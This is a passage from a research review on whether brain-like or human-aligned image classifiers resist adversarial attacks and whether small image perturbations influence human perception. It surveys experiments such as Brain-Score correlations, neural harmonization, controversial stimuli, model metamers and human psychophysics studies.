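Switching from PGD to the stronger AutoAttack lowers these models' accuracy by only 1.6 to 4.3 points, as one would expect from models that do not hide their gradients. By contrast, the multi-resolution ensemble lost about 50 points on CIFAR-10 when evaluators adapted the attack to it. That left it with 11% accuracy, compared with the 74% that Bartoldson et al. reached with adversarial training on the same dataset and at the same perturbation budget.

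The evidence for a real effect is stronger for the simulated V1, since much of its advantage remained with the noise off. But its 51% was measured against attacks no larger than 1/255, a quarter of the ℓ∞ budget in the table above, and it has no AutoAttack score. The gains from mouse V1 and monkey IT are plausible, but they would need to survive an adaptive attack like the one that defeated the ensemble before anyone could rely on them for security.

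The biological methods take less computation than adversarial training and reduce accuracy less. Adversarial training with ten attack steps per image takes roughly ten times the computation of ordinary training, and in the 2020 comparison it lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 13 points on unaltered images and 6 on corrupted ones. The simulated V1 lowered accuracy by 4 points on unaltered images, raised it by 1 on corrupted ones, and needed no attacks during training. That could suit a developer who is mainly worried about noise and bad weather and would welcome a little protection against weak attacks. The accuracy argument is weaker now, though, because the adversarially trained Swin-L in the table classifies nearly 80% of unaltered images correctly. That is more than plain ResNet-50 did in 2020, although Swin-L is a much larger network.

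Dapello and his co-authors also suggested combining the two approaches by adding adversarial training to their front end. This would show whether the biology contributes anything that adversarial training does not. The two may overlap, because adversarially trained ResNet-50 models predicted the responses of monkey V1 neurons better than every ordinary network in the 2020 study, and about as well as the simulation built for that purpose, even though their training used no biological data.

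## Are the more human-like models also the more robust ones?

Experiments that alter one model at a time can separate cause from effect, but they cover only a few architectures and methods. Other researchers have measured human-likeness and resistance to attack across large collections of trained models, and checked whether the two are correlated. If human-like perception protected models in general, the most human-like ones should also be the hardest to fool. Researchers can also start with models known to resist attacks and compare their judgments with those of people shown the same images.

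### From alignment scores to robustness

Hoak and colleagues took 144 ImageNet classifiers from the Brain-Score library and collected their results on 105 benchmarks. Some benchmarks are neural, using human brain scans and monkey recordings, some are behavioural, and the "engineering" ones mostly measure accuracy on ordinary, distorted or unusual pictures. They then ran AutoAttack on every model at three small ℓ∞ budgets. The table gives the percentage of the variation in accuracy under attack that each average score explains. An asterisk marks results that are not statistically significant (p > 0.05).

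| Budget (0–255 scale) | Neural | Behavioural | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.4 | 5.7 | 19.4 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.2* | 7.4 |
| 1 | 2.9* | 0.0* | 2.3* |

The relation is weak at an attack size of a quarter of a pixel step and gone by a full step, which is only a quarter of the size that robust ImageNet models usually train against. Differences in ordinary accuracy may explain part of the correlation at the smallest sizes. When the attack is tiny, a model still classifies many pictures correctly, so its accuracy under attack depends partly on how many it got right without the attack. Better classifiers also do well on engineering benchmarks, almost by definition.

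Averages can hide individual benchmarks that matter, so the researchers also correlated models' scores on each of the 105 benchmarks with their accuracy under attack. At the largest attack budget, the neural benchmark that best predicted accuracy measured similarity to how monkey V2, the visual area after V1, responds to natural textures. Benchmarks based on brain scans tended to correlate negatively with accuracy. The best predictors among the engineering benchmarks were tests that set shape against texture, such as a cat shape filled with elephant skin.

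A model scores well on these last tests by naming the shape, so the results show that models which go by shape, as people do, are somewhat harder to attack. Hoak and colleagues are less clear about what the tests measure. They summarise the best predictors as measuring "selectivity toward texture or shape", which could mean a preference for either one, and in the first version of the paper they described them as assessing a preference for texture over shape. The finding about shape is compatible with the V2 result, since a model can respond to textures much as a monkey's neurons do and still rely on outlines to name the object.

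One group of behavioural benchmarks bears more directly on human weaknesses, using silhouettes whose parts have been broken up or rearranged. People have trouble recognising these, while networks do better because they rely less on how the parts fit together. Models that matched people on these tests tended to be more robust to attacks at the smallest budget. It is debatable, though, whether failing to recognise a bear with misplaced legs is a weakness.

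"Strong predictor" is also a relative term in this study. The published chart of correlations runs from −0.4 to 0.4, and a correlation of 0.4 accounts for about 16% of the variation. With 105 benchmarks and three budgets, there are 315 correlations, and about 16 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The shape results are more believable because several related tests agree and earlier work found the same thing.

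The researchers also plotted the models so that those with similar benchmark results lay close together, and found that the most robust ones formed a tight cluster. They concluded that a particular kind of alignment leads to robustness. But some of the 144 models were adversarially trained, and the plot does not separate them from the rest. Adversarially trained models might well end up with similar benchmark results, in which case the cluster would reflect their shared training method.

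### Can a little alignment be worse than none?

A U-shaped relationship could also produce a weak overall correlation. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, argue that models should do well when their similarity judgements match people's closely or hardly at all, and worst in between. They model learning from people as communication over a noisy channel.

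Alice and Bob each have their own mental arrangement of n familiar objects. Alice sees a new object and tells Bob where it belongs by answering questions such as "is it closer to the cat than to the lorry?" If the two arrangements match perfectly, Bob needs on the order of d × log n answers to place the object, where d is the number of dimensions. If the arrangements differ, a fraction ε of Alice's answers are wrong from Bob's point of view, just as if a noisy line had flipped them. Information theory gives the useful content of each answer, in bits, as

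C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

and Bob needs at least 1/C times as many answers as he would without errors:

| Agreement between Alice and Bob | Answers needed, relative to perfect agreement |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 1.9 |
| 70% | 8.4 |
| 50% | no number is enough |
| 30% | 8.4 |
| 10% | 1.9 |

The bottom rows mirror the top ones because Bob can reverse Alice's answers if he knows she is nearly always wrong. A person teaching a model a new category from a few labelled pictures is in Alice's position, so the theory predicts a U-shaped curve for learning from few examples.

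Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested 491 models against more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people, and did find the best learning at the two ends. They found a similar pattern in accuracy on unusual pictures. These are the percentages correct when they ranked the models by one of their three alignment measures:

| | Five most aligned | Five nearest the average | Five least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
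| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 59.9 | 10.3 | 30.9 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and so on) | 61.6 | 39.2 | 51.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.1 | 26.9 | 38.1 |

The theory and data match less closely than they appear to. The theoretical curve is lowest at 50% agreement, so its left side contains only models that agree with people less often than chance. The empirical curve is centred on the average alignment of the 491 models, which need not be 50%. A network whose arrangement of objects is unrelated to people's should be near the bottom of the theoretical curve, but the least aligned models did fairly well. They may have done well for reasons other than their alignment. One family, BEiT, combined very low alignment with strong learning in every version tested. Each column of the table also contains only five models, and across all 491 the correlations between these accuracies and squared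 distance from average alignment were modest, from 0.11 to 0.24.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths offer an argument about adversarial attacks but don't test it. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs, and they claim the U-shape only for few-shot learning and unfamiliar kinds of picture. They suggest that highly aligned models should also resist adversarial examples, since choosing such an example amounts to choosing an input on which the model and a person disagree. But they measure average agreement on randomly drawn comparisons. If a model agrees with people on 99% of those, an attacker can still use an optimiser to search for inputs in the remaining 1%.

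### Where the successful perturbations fall

Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, think the parts of a picture that an attack changes matter a great deal. Accuracy under attack does not measure this. They propose that fooling a good model should require large perturbations to the features people use. If an attack has to spoil a monkey's face to fool a model, they reason, people will also find the monkey harder to recognise, which defeats the purpose of the attack. In effect, they recommend replacing machine-specific weaknesses with ones that people share, and they count this as a success.

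They tested 283 models on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. For each picture they searched for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changed the model's label, and they called the average length of these perturbations the model's perturbation tolerance. They then compared each perturbation with a map from ClickMe, a project in which people marked the parts of a picture that help them recognise the object. These parts are usually the face of an animal, the front and wheels of a car, or the cockpit and wings of a plane. A correlation of 1 between the perturbation and the map would mean the attack concentrated on exactly the parts people rely on.

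More accurate models tolerated larger perturbations (a correlation of 0.70), but those perturbations overlapped less with the human maps (−0.53). MixNet-L, which classified 79% of ImageNet pictures correctly, had an overlap of 0.38. The most accurate model, a very large transformer at nearly 90%, had an overlap of −0.15, so attacks on it tended to fall outside the areas people look at.

The team then tried to get both with a training method called the neural harmonizer. It adds a term to the usual loss:

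total loss = classification loss + λ₁ × difference between the model's importance map and people's + a penalty on large weights

The model's importance map is its gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows where small changes would affect its answer most. The training compares this map with the ClickMe map at several levels of blur, using nearly 200,000 pictures. Attacks on the 14 harmonised models overlapped with the human maps more than attacks on any other model did. A harmonised ResNet-50 had a tolerance of 14.69, compared with 23.95 for a robust ResNet-50, but was 14 percentage points more accurate on unaltered pictures. *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, a later version of the work by Feng, Linsley and colleagues, reports that adversarial training and harmonisation both raise tolerance and overlap, but only harmonised models keep their accuracy.

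This looks like the strongest evidence in the literature that training can deliberately swap one set of weaknesses for another, but the measurement is flawed. Harmonisation trains the gradient to point at the parts of an image that people use, and the attack follows a gradient, so it will change those parts even if a smaller perturbation in the background would also have worked. The attack had only three steps, far too few to settle this, and a weak attack exaggerates the tolerance of every model it fails to exploit fully. A similar pattern appeared in a very small trial with a stronger attack. Nobody has published AutoAttack results for these models alongside the overlap scores. They would be useful because gradient masking has made other defences look more robust than they were.

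No one tested the perturbed pictures on people either. The overlap score measures where a perturbation falls, but a weakness is shared only if people also give the wrong answer. An attack can concentrate on a monkey's face and still leave it easy to recognize.

### Do robust models put images in the same categories as people?

Two accurate classifiers agree on almost every ordinary photograph, so photographs are a poor way to find out which is more like a person. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, introduced images built to make models disagree. To get an image that model A calls a 7 and model B calls a 3, their program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to raise this score:

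min { p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

Here p_A(7) is the probability model A gives that a 7 is present. If model A gives 0.9 to a 7 and 0.05 to a 3, and model B gives 0.8 to a 3 and 0.1 to a 7, the score is the smallest of 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9, which is 0.8. The experimenters kept images that scored at least 0.75 and asked people what they saw. People cannot agree with both models, so at least one model disagrees with people on every such image. The method doesn't need a correct answer, so the experimenters don't have to assume that a perturbed image keeps its original label.

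Thirty people judged 720 of these images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. When the images targeted two ordinary networks, they usually looked like meaningless clutter to people, although both models confidently classified them as digits. When one of the two models had been adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget, traces of real digits appeared, and people's answers tended to match that model's. A third kind of model, which learns what each digit looks like and selects the digit that best explains the image, predicted human answers best, but no model fully accounted for them.

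These results suggested that robust models are more human-like than ordinary ones. To find out how human-like they are in absolute terms, Reznik and colleagues looked for images on which pairs of robust ImageNet models disagreed. Earlier attempts with such pairs had often produced images that people couldn't recognise, so the team searched only among pictures that BigGAN, an image generator trained on photographs, can produce. BigGAN turns a list of numbers into a picture. In each of up to 500 rounds, the program tried 22 lists and adjusted them toward those that made the two models disagree most. It didn't use the models' gradients, so gradient masking could not have affected the results.

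The four targets were the robust ResNet-101, ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L described earlier, which make six pairs. The experimenters used eight categories (among them lion, golden retriever, race car and container ship), which can be assigned to the two models of a pair in 56 ways. They kept the three most divisive images for each assignment, which gave 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images. Sixty people each judged 168 images without a time limit, choosing between the two models' labels, and ten people saw each image.

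| Predictor | Agreement with individual people (%) |
|---|---|
| Each of the four models, on images that targeted it | 48.6–51.3 |
| The same models, on images that targeted other pairs | 64.6–72.0 |
| 17 further robust models, on all images | 60.7–73.2 (average 67.3) |
| Another person | 81.3 |
| The majority of the other nine people | 85.0–86.8 |

On the images that targeted them, the models predicted people's answers no better than chance. This held even for images on which all ten people agreed and for answers people were certain of. When the team also took confidence into account, the two convolutional networks showed a weak correspondence with people.

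The design partly forced this result. The two models in a pair always gave opposite answers, so each human response matched exactly one of them, and the average over the four models had to be 50%. But individual models could have scored higher or lower. Reznik and colleagues checked this with a simulation in which they treated one model's preferences as the truth about human vision, added enough random variation to match the real participants, and generated 60 artificial observers. The chosen model agreed with those observers on 85.5% to 87.9% of the images that targeted it, so the experiment would have identified a good model of human vision if one of the four had been one.

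The simulation leaves open another possibility, since four models that resembled people equally well but made their mistakes on different images would also have scored about 50% each. The chance result therefore shows that none of the four was closer to people than the others, but it is weaker evidence of how far they all were from people. The 17 models not used to make the images are a better guide to that distance. They agreed with a person 67.3% of the time, 14 percentage points less often than another person did, and with one another about as often (67.2%).

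Among those 17 models, agreement with people did not correlate significantly with accuracy, robustness or size. With so few models, though, a correlation would have to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so the analysis could have missed a moderate one.

All 21 models had been trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255. Because the study included no ordinary models, it cannot show whether adversarial training made the models more or less like people. Adversarial training is only meant to make a model stable close to its training photographs. The study's images lay well outside that range, where the training does not determine the boundaries between categories, so the models did not fail at what they were trained to do. The comparison was also unavoidably uneven, because the experimenters could build images against a particular model but not against a particular person. Individual people may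 have blind spots that nobody has the means to find.

### What adversarial training changes

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* provides the missing comparison with ordinary models. In human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical, such as a pure yellow light and a suitable mixture of red and green. To make metamers for a network, the experimenters recorded its activity at one stage for, say, a photograph of a dog. They then adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until it produced almost the same activity at that stage. Every later stage therefore responds to the new image almost as it would to the photograph. If the network is insensitive to the same differences as people are, people should see a dog in the new image too.

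People mostly didn't recognize metamers made from ordinary networks. When asked to choose among 16 categories, they were close to guessing on metamers from the late stages, many of which looked like static. Adversarial attacks exploit a network's sensitivity to changes that people ignore, whereas metamers exploit its insensitivity to changes that people find very large. A network could lose one of these faults and keep the other.

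Adversarial training reduced both the models' vulnerability to adversarial examples and their mismatch with human perception. In every architecture tested, it made metamers (synthetic images that produce nearly the same response in a model as a natural image) easier for people to recognise, though those generated from late model stages remained harder to recognise than natural images. Neither training with random perturbations of the same size nor training on stylised images, which increases shape bias, made the metamers easier to recognise.

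More robustness did not bring more recognisable metamers, however. The two had a correlation of 0.73 across 26 visual models, but most of this came from the gap between models with adversarial training and those without. Among 25 adversarially trained models, which varied widely in robustness, the correlation fell to 0.31 and was no longer significant. The two equally robust AlexNets from the earlier comparison also differed, with people recognising the metamers of the one with simple smoothing much more often than those of the one with the simulated V1. Models' scores for similarity to the brain had no significant relation to metamer recognition for any visual area.

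The experiment also gives some evidence about why robust models behave more like humans. The metamers that people could recognise were mostly the ones that other networks could recognise too, and adversarial training made metamers easier for both to recognise. The experimenters infer that adversarial training removes quirks peculiar to one network rather than adding new features. The results with controversial stimuli fit this, since the models disagreed with people most on images that targeted them specifically. If the inference is right, any weaknesses that robust models share with people are more likely to be left over from before adversarial training than imported by it. This argument is indirect, because the metamers were not designed to mislead people.

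A model can also approach human performance on a particular kind of image damage without human data. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, covered pictures with semi-transparent coloured shapes, like those in some CAPTCHAs. Six people sorted the pictures into ten categories and were right more than 93% of the time at every strength of mask. An ordinary ResNet-50 did badly even with the faintest mask. After three more rounds of training, with similar masks on half of the pictures, it came close to the human scores. But this training did not help with masks in new colours, although a change of colour hardly troubles people.

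At the strongest setting, even the best networks in the human comparison got about 13% of the pictures wrong, perhaps six points more than people did. That gap rests on only 150 human answers per setting, and the comparison did not include DINOv2-G, the most robust network in the wider study. The masks were also fixed patterns, not optimised for individual pictures. For this kind of change, at least, people had very few weaknesses for the networks to inherit, and nearly all of the networks' weaknesses were machine-specific.

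### Why robustness scores cannot reveal an exchange

Suppose an attack fools a model on 40 of 100 pictures, always with perturbations that people ignore. After a developer makes the model more human-like, the attack succeeds on 30 pictures, and on 20 of these it uses perturbations that also mislead people and had no effect on the old model. The developer has imported 20 human weaknesses, but the model's accuracy under attack has risen from 60% to 70%. A study that correlates human alignment with AutoAttack results would count the new model as both more human-like and more robust.

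A robustness score counts a model's failures whether or not people would share them. Recording the perturbations would help only a little, because an attack stops at the first one that works. If one change to a picture would fool only the model and another would fool people too, which one the attack finds is largely chance. Linsley and colleagues come closest to an answer by examining where the perturbations fall, but a perturbation can fall on the parts of an image that matter to people without fooling them.

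Alignment scores cannot fill this gap because they mostly come from images that nobody designed to mislead people. Controversial stimuli are a partial exception because they were optimised, but they targeted models, and the models were judged against what most people saw. A model that shares a human error therefore gets credit for it, and that credit is indistinguishable from credit for seeing correctly.

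## Can small image changes mislead people?

Perturbations computed on ordinary networks influence people, though far less than they influence other networks. How much less depends on what counts as an influence. Experimenters have found that these perturbations cause extra errors under time pressure and bias choices between similar pictures. For example, people who barely have time to look at a perturbed photograph of a cat might answer "dog" more often, or they might clearly see a cat but pick it as the more dog-like of two almost identical cats. No experiment with ordinary networks has shown that a small perturbation changes what people see when they can look properly, such as making them see a dog instead of a cat. Perturbations computed on robust models affect people more.

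### More mistakes at a glance

Elsayed and colleagues had to rely on transfer, so they tried to make their perturbations transfer as widely as possible. They computed each perturbation against ten ImageNet networks together, because one that fools several networks at once is more likely to fool another. They also put a simulated retina in front of the networks to blur each picture increasingly with distance from its centre, basing the amount of blur on measurements of monkey vision and the viewer's distance from the screen. This kept the attack from relying on fine detail that a person looking at the middle of the picture would miss.

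Thirty-eight people took part. Each session used one pair of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. A picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast noise patterns for 20 milliseconds each. The participant pressed one of two buttons to choose a category. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 on the 0–255 scale, four times the limit of 8 that researchers often use against networks, and the changes were visible on the screen.

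To test whether noise of this size caused mistakes just by making the picture harder to see, the experimenters also turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped version has the same size and texture but no longer lines up with the object. On two networks not used in the optimisation, the upright perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers.

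People also made more mistakes with the upright perturbations. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the difference. It presents the 2018 data again as the first of its five experiments, with the same 38 people, so the two publications count as one finding, not as a finding and a replication. Not everyone showed the effect. With cats and dogs, 22 of 35 people were less accurate on upright perturbations than on flipped ones, compared with 23 of 32 for vegetables and 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes. The average difference for spiders and snakes was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

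Extra mistakes don't show that the perturbation pushed people toward a particular category. With two buttons, someone who can't make out the cat will still press "dog" half the time. So Elsayed and his co-authors added a condition in which both answers were wrong. For example, they might show an aeroplane perturbed toward "dog" when the only buttons were "cat" and "dog". If the perturbation only made the image harder to recognise, people should have chosen the targeted category half the time, but all three groups chose it significantly more often than that. The perturbation budget in this condition was 40, not 32, and the result is a bias in forced choice rather than an induced error, because participants could not choose a correct answer.

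In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) object that the study looks at edge cases. People were right only about 75% of the time even on unperturbed pictures, and the categories in each pair resemble each other. The pictures were also 14.2 degrees wide, far wider than the central two degrees or so where vision is sharpest. Wichmann and Geirhos consider these choices sensible for detecting a small effect but a poor guide to ordinary recognition, which seems fair. The experiment shows that some perturbations can tip an already uncertain decision in the direction the networks predict.

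### A bias with no time limit

Veerabadran and his co-authors, several of whom had worked on the 2018 study, wanted to avoid its time limit and large perturbations. But a person with enough time will call a picture of an omelette an omelette, even if an attacker has faintly perturbed it towards "cat". They therefore showed two versions of the same picture side by side and asked which looked more like some category, for instance which omelette was more cat-like. Because the obvious content is the same in both versions, only the perturbations can make a difference to the choice.

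The participants worked online, at their own pace, with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16. Because the experimenters couldn't control anyone's screen or seating, they computed the perturbations to keep working when the picture is rotated, resized or shifted. Three experiments used different pairs:

| | The two versions of the picture | What the design rules out | What doubt remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2 (389 people) | One perturbed toward its true category, one away from it | Confusion about the question, since "which cat is more cat-like?" makes sense | One perturbation may just sharpen the picture and the other blur it |
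| Experiment 3 (396 people) | One perturbed toward another category, one with the same perturbation flipped left to right | A difference in the size or texture of the perturbations | People may pick whichever picture looks more distorted |
| Experiment 4 (389 people) | Perturbed toward two different categories, such as cat and truck | A general preference for one of the pictures | The question is odd, and people may interpret it differently |

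Experiment 4 is the most convincing of the three. The researchers asked people to choose the more cat-like version in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. Someone who preferred the sharper or noisier version would choose it both times, but people's choices changed with the question. The researchers also checked the doubt about experiment 3. The perturbed pictures did look more distorted than the flipped controls, but people's choices did not depend on how distorted a picture looked.

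Averaged over the four budgets, people chose the version that the networks predicted about 54% of the time in experiment 2 and about 56% in experiments 3 and 4. Guessing would give 50%. The bias grew with the budget and varied by category, but it was above chance for every category tested. It was reliable even at a budget of 2, where people in experiment 4 chose the predicted version on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network not used to compute the perturbations.

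A figure of 52% would result if the perturbation decided 4% of the choices and the rest were random. For the network, the perturbation would have to decide about 71%. Each person judged roughly 24 pairs at each budget, so the effect amounts to half a pair per person, which is too small to detect in an individual. It was detectable only because 389 people made more than 9,000 such judgements between them. Some participants were probably not paying attention, which would pull the average toward 50%, but the researchers think this explains little of the gap between people and networks.

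Participants made few mistakes when they had to name the object in a single perturbed picture, even at a budget of 16, so these choices do not mean that anyone saw a cat in the omelette. Google DeepMind (2024), where several of the researchers worked, says in its summary that people still see the original class clearly. Almost none of these perturbations count as a human weakness if that means changing the answer most people give. They reveal a sensitivity that people share with networks, but in people it is usually too weak to matter when the picture's real content is also available.

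People and networks share at least part of this sensitivity. Pictures that swayed an independent network more also tended to sway people more, though the correlations were low (0.13 to 0.29). The perturbations came from ordinary networks, so a model that kept the shared sensitivity after a human-alignment step would be retaining a weakness it already had rather than importing one from people.

No independent team appears to have repeated either study by late 2026, although the responses from the 2023 experiments are public. Reznik and colleagues, who did the nearest recent work, did not test small changes to photographs. They caution that a perturbation can transfer between two systems that correspond only partly, so transfer to people does not show that people and models have the same category boundaries.

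In contrast, *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020) found that perturbations tailored to ordinary networks were generally ineffective on people and on neurons in monkeys, although images designed with a model of those neurons did change people's answers. The conflict with the earlier result is smaller than it looks, because this experiment tested whether people switched category and had only four or five people judge each image. It would not have detected a preference of two percentage points.

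### Does the choice of network matter?

Networks of two quite different designs produce perturbations that affect people. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture and combines the results layer by layer, roughly as the visual cortex does. A self-attention network cuts the picture into patches and combines information from all of them from the start, which is much less like the cortex. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated experiment 4 with networks of each kind that were trained on the same data and were about equally accurate on ImageNet (86.3% and 86.6%). People chose the predicted version 51.5% of the time when the perturbations came from convolutional networks and 52.5% when they came from self-attention networks. Both figures were above chance, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.062).

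To compare the two kinds of network directly, the researchers used each to perturb a picture toward the same category, at a budget of 16, and asked 396 people which version looked more like that category. People chose the self-attention version 60% to 63% of the time, a much clearer result. The self-attention networks' perturbations followed the picture's edges more closely, and people tended to choose the version with stronger edges (a correlation of 0.16). These networks also had a somewhat higher shape bias, 46.9% against 41.7%. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that self-attention networks' perturbations work better on people because these networks may represent images more as people do.

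However, the direct comparison lacks the safeguard that made experiment 4 convincing. A perturbation with crisp edges might make an omelette look slightly more like a cat, but also more like a bottle or anything else with an outline. To rule this out, the experimenters could have asked which version looked more like a category neither perturbation targeted. The test that did change the question found only the one-point difference. There is good evidence, then, that perturbations from both designs transfer to people, but it is much less certain that those from self-attention models transfer better.

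Copying biology does not seem to have been necessary for the effect to transfer to people. Elsayed and his co-authors suspected that the simulated retina was important for this transfer, but in later work by Veerabadran and colleagues, adding it produced no reliably strong increase in the bias. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images, which a network can learn from photographs regardless of its architecture.

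### Can people read the machine's mistakes?

A separate dispute concerns "fooling images", patterns that look like nothing in particular to people but that a network confidently labels as an object. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine had labelled such pictures and asked them to guess the label. For a round golden blob, the choice might be between "bagel", the network's answer, and "pinwheel", a label taken from another picture. People chose the network's label 74% of the time. The study's eight experiments, with 1,800 people in total, also used pictures like television static, altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and three-dimensional objects with misleading textures. In each experiment, most participants matched the network more often than chance would predict. They did so even when the question was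 "What is this?" rather than what the machine had answered, with 48 labels to choose from.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, argue that this way of counting exaggerates the agreement. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a guesser can expect one match, so a person with two matches counted as agreeing with the machine. By their calculation, about 45% of blindfolded participants would have passed. They worked out the average agreement from the same data:

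| Task | People who beat chance (%) | Average agreement (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, random alternative label | 98 | 74.2 | 50 |
| Fooling images, network's second choice as the alternative | 91 | 61.6 | 50 |
| Fooling images, 48 labels | 88 | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| Static, eight pictures to choose from | 81 | 29.0 | 12.5 |
| Altered digits | 89 | 16.0 | 11.1 |
| Photographs with a patch of noise | 87 | 73.5 | 50 |
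| Three-dimensional objects | 83 | 59.6 | 50 |

People's agreement with the network was also uneven. A few of the fooling images were good pictures of the thing the network named, such as a chain-link fence. When people chose from 48 labels, they matched the network at or below chance on 21 of the 48 images, and the network's label ranked ninth or tenth in popularity on average.

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using crude features such as colour to eliminate unlikely labels. One image contained a glowing orange curve, which the network called a volcano with more than 99% confidence. "Volcano" was no longer an easy guess when the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can all contain such a curve. Over ten images, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time when given alternatives of this kind and 49.8% of the time when given random ones, where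 chance was 25%. Choosing other fooling images for the same ten categories could push agreement below chance. The team also generated new static-like images for two networks, and people did no better than chance on any single image.

Zhou and Firestone expected people to fail on some adversarial images. They doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the best-known one, a photograph of a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon. They attributed this to the limits of the eye, not to how people recognise objects, because the perturbation there is often too small to change any pixel on a monitor. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight can't be the main explanation, because the same algorithm produces some images that people can interpret and others that they can't. Other attacks change an object's colour or pose, which people see clearly but ignore. This answers the eyesight explanation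 for fooling images. The limits of the eye may still matter for perturbations of one or two levels, though the paired pictures show that a change of two levels has some effect on people.

The two teams disagree more about terminology than about the facts. People can pick up some of the features that a network used, which helps them choose between labels but is not enough to identify the object in most of these images. Zhou and Firestone distinguish looking like something from looking to be that thing. For example, a cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. Their participants, and those who compared omelettes, were judging what a picture looks like. A network must return a label either way, so it cannot give that judgment separately.

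Zhou and Firestone also predicted that people will tend to judge that an attack's images resemble the target category if the attack produces visible noise, transfers well and works on a system with human-level accuracy. They called this the "knowable noise" conjecture. Dujmović and colleagues came close to testing it with 20 fooling images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. People matched the networks' label well above chance when the alternatives were random, but slightly below chance when the alternatives shared the image's obvious features. Whether the conjecture holds therefore depends on which alternative labels people are given.

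### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos set a much harder test for human vulnerability. An attacker can take any photograph and find a tiny perturbation that makes an ordinary ResNet-50 assign it to any other chosen category, such as labeling a picture of bananas "crocodile". They conjecture that this is impossible with people. They would consider the conjecture refuted if people chose "crocodile" over "banana" after looking straight at the picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, with no pixel value changed by more than 1% of its range, or about 2.5 levels.

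Their article predates the paired-picture experiments, which meet several of these conditions. Those experiments used budgets as low as 2, unlimited viewing and categories as unrelated as elephants and clocks. But they do not refute the conjecture, because the experiments that asked about a category other than the true one did not offer the true one as an answer. People who find one omelette slightly more cat-like than another would still choose "omelette" over "cat". People's low error rate when naming single pictures at a budget of 16, six times the conjecture's limit, is evidence for the conjecture.

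Wichmann and Geirhos go further and call it a myth that humans suffer from adversarial vulnerability. This does not follow from the conjecture, which only concerns attacks that work on any picture and for any target. Ordinary networks are that vulnerable, but the robust Swin-L withstood AutoAttack on most pictures, and that doesn't show it has no adversarial weaknesses. People, too, could be safe on nearly all pictures and vulnerable on a few. Elsayed and his co-authors showed one possible case, a photograph of a cat that already looked rather like a dog and looked even more like one after a perturbation of 8, even when viewed for a long time. Wichmann and Geirhos would exclude this image as ambiguous, since attacks on networks don't need ambiguous images to work.

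There is also a theoretical reason to expect people to have some weaknesses. Ford and colleagues (2019), whose work Veerabadran and colleagues discuss, argue that any classifier that makes mistakes on noisy images must also be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations of ordinary images. People make mistakes on noisy images too. The argument does not imply that people have the same weak spots as a network, or that equally small perturbations would mislead them.

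Researchers can search for these weak spots more thoroughly in networks than in people, because nobody can optimise a perturbation against a particular person. Wichmann and Geirhos acknowledge that people provide no gradients, answer differently from one trial to the next, and are influenced by what they saw before. It is therefore fairer to compare the human 52% with the 85.3% for a network attacked by transfer than with the near-total failure of a network attacked with its own gradients. Even then, the attack on the network has an advantage, because the target network resembles the ones used to compute the perturbation. The small human effect is a minimum, and a better search might find a larger one.

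Wichmann and Geirhos doubt that a search for tiny image changes that mislead people would find much, because people recognise objects mainly by shape and such changes cannot move an object's outline. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, since training a network on stylised images raises its shape bias but barely protects it from attacks. If shape protects people, how they extract it must matter too.

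### What extra viewing time does

Elsayed and his co-authors reported that their typical images did not fool people who had no time limit. Signals from the eye first travel forward through the visual areas, much as signals do in a standard network. Later activity also runs sideways within each area and back from higher areas to lower ones, which researchers call recurrent processing. Researchers think that noise patterns shown straight after a picture cut this later stage short. One of the two explanations Elsayed and his co-authors proposed is that recurrent processing may correct errors made on the first pass, in which case a designer might make a network more robust by copying it.

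The rival explanation is that people remain highly vulnerable even when they take their time, but to perturbations that standard networks cannot reveal. Networks without recurrent connections would then be poorly suited to finding the brain's weaknesses, because the brain has such connections. Adding them to a model might make it better at producing images that mislead people, and would not necessarily make the model safer.

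Recurrent processing helps with difficult pictures. In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion* (2017), people recognised objects about 80% of the time when only 35% of the object was visible. A noise mask disrupted recognition most for the pictures to which the visual cortex responded later, as recorded by electrodes implanted in epilepsy patients. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* reports that recurrent activity also contributes to recognising objects in plain view. These findings make a protective role for recurrence more credible, but neither concerns adversarial perturbations.

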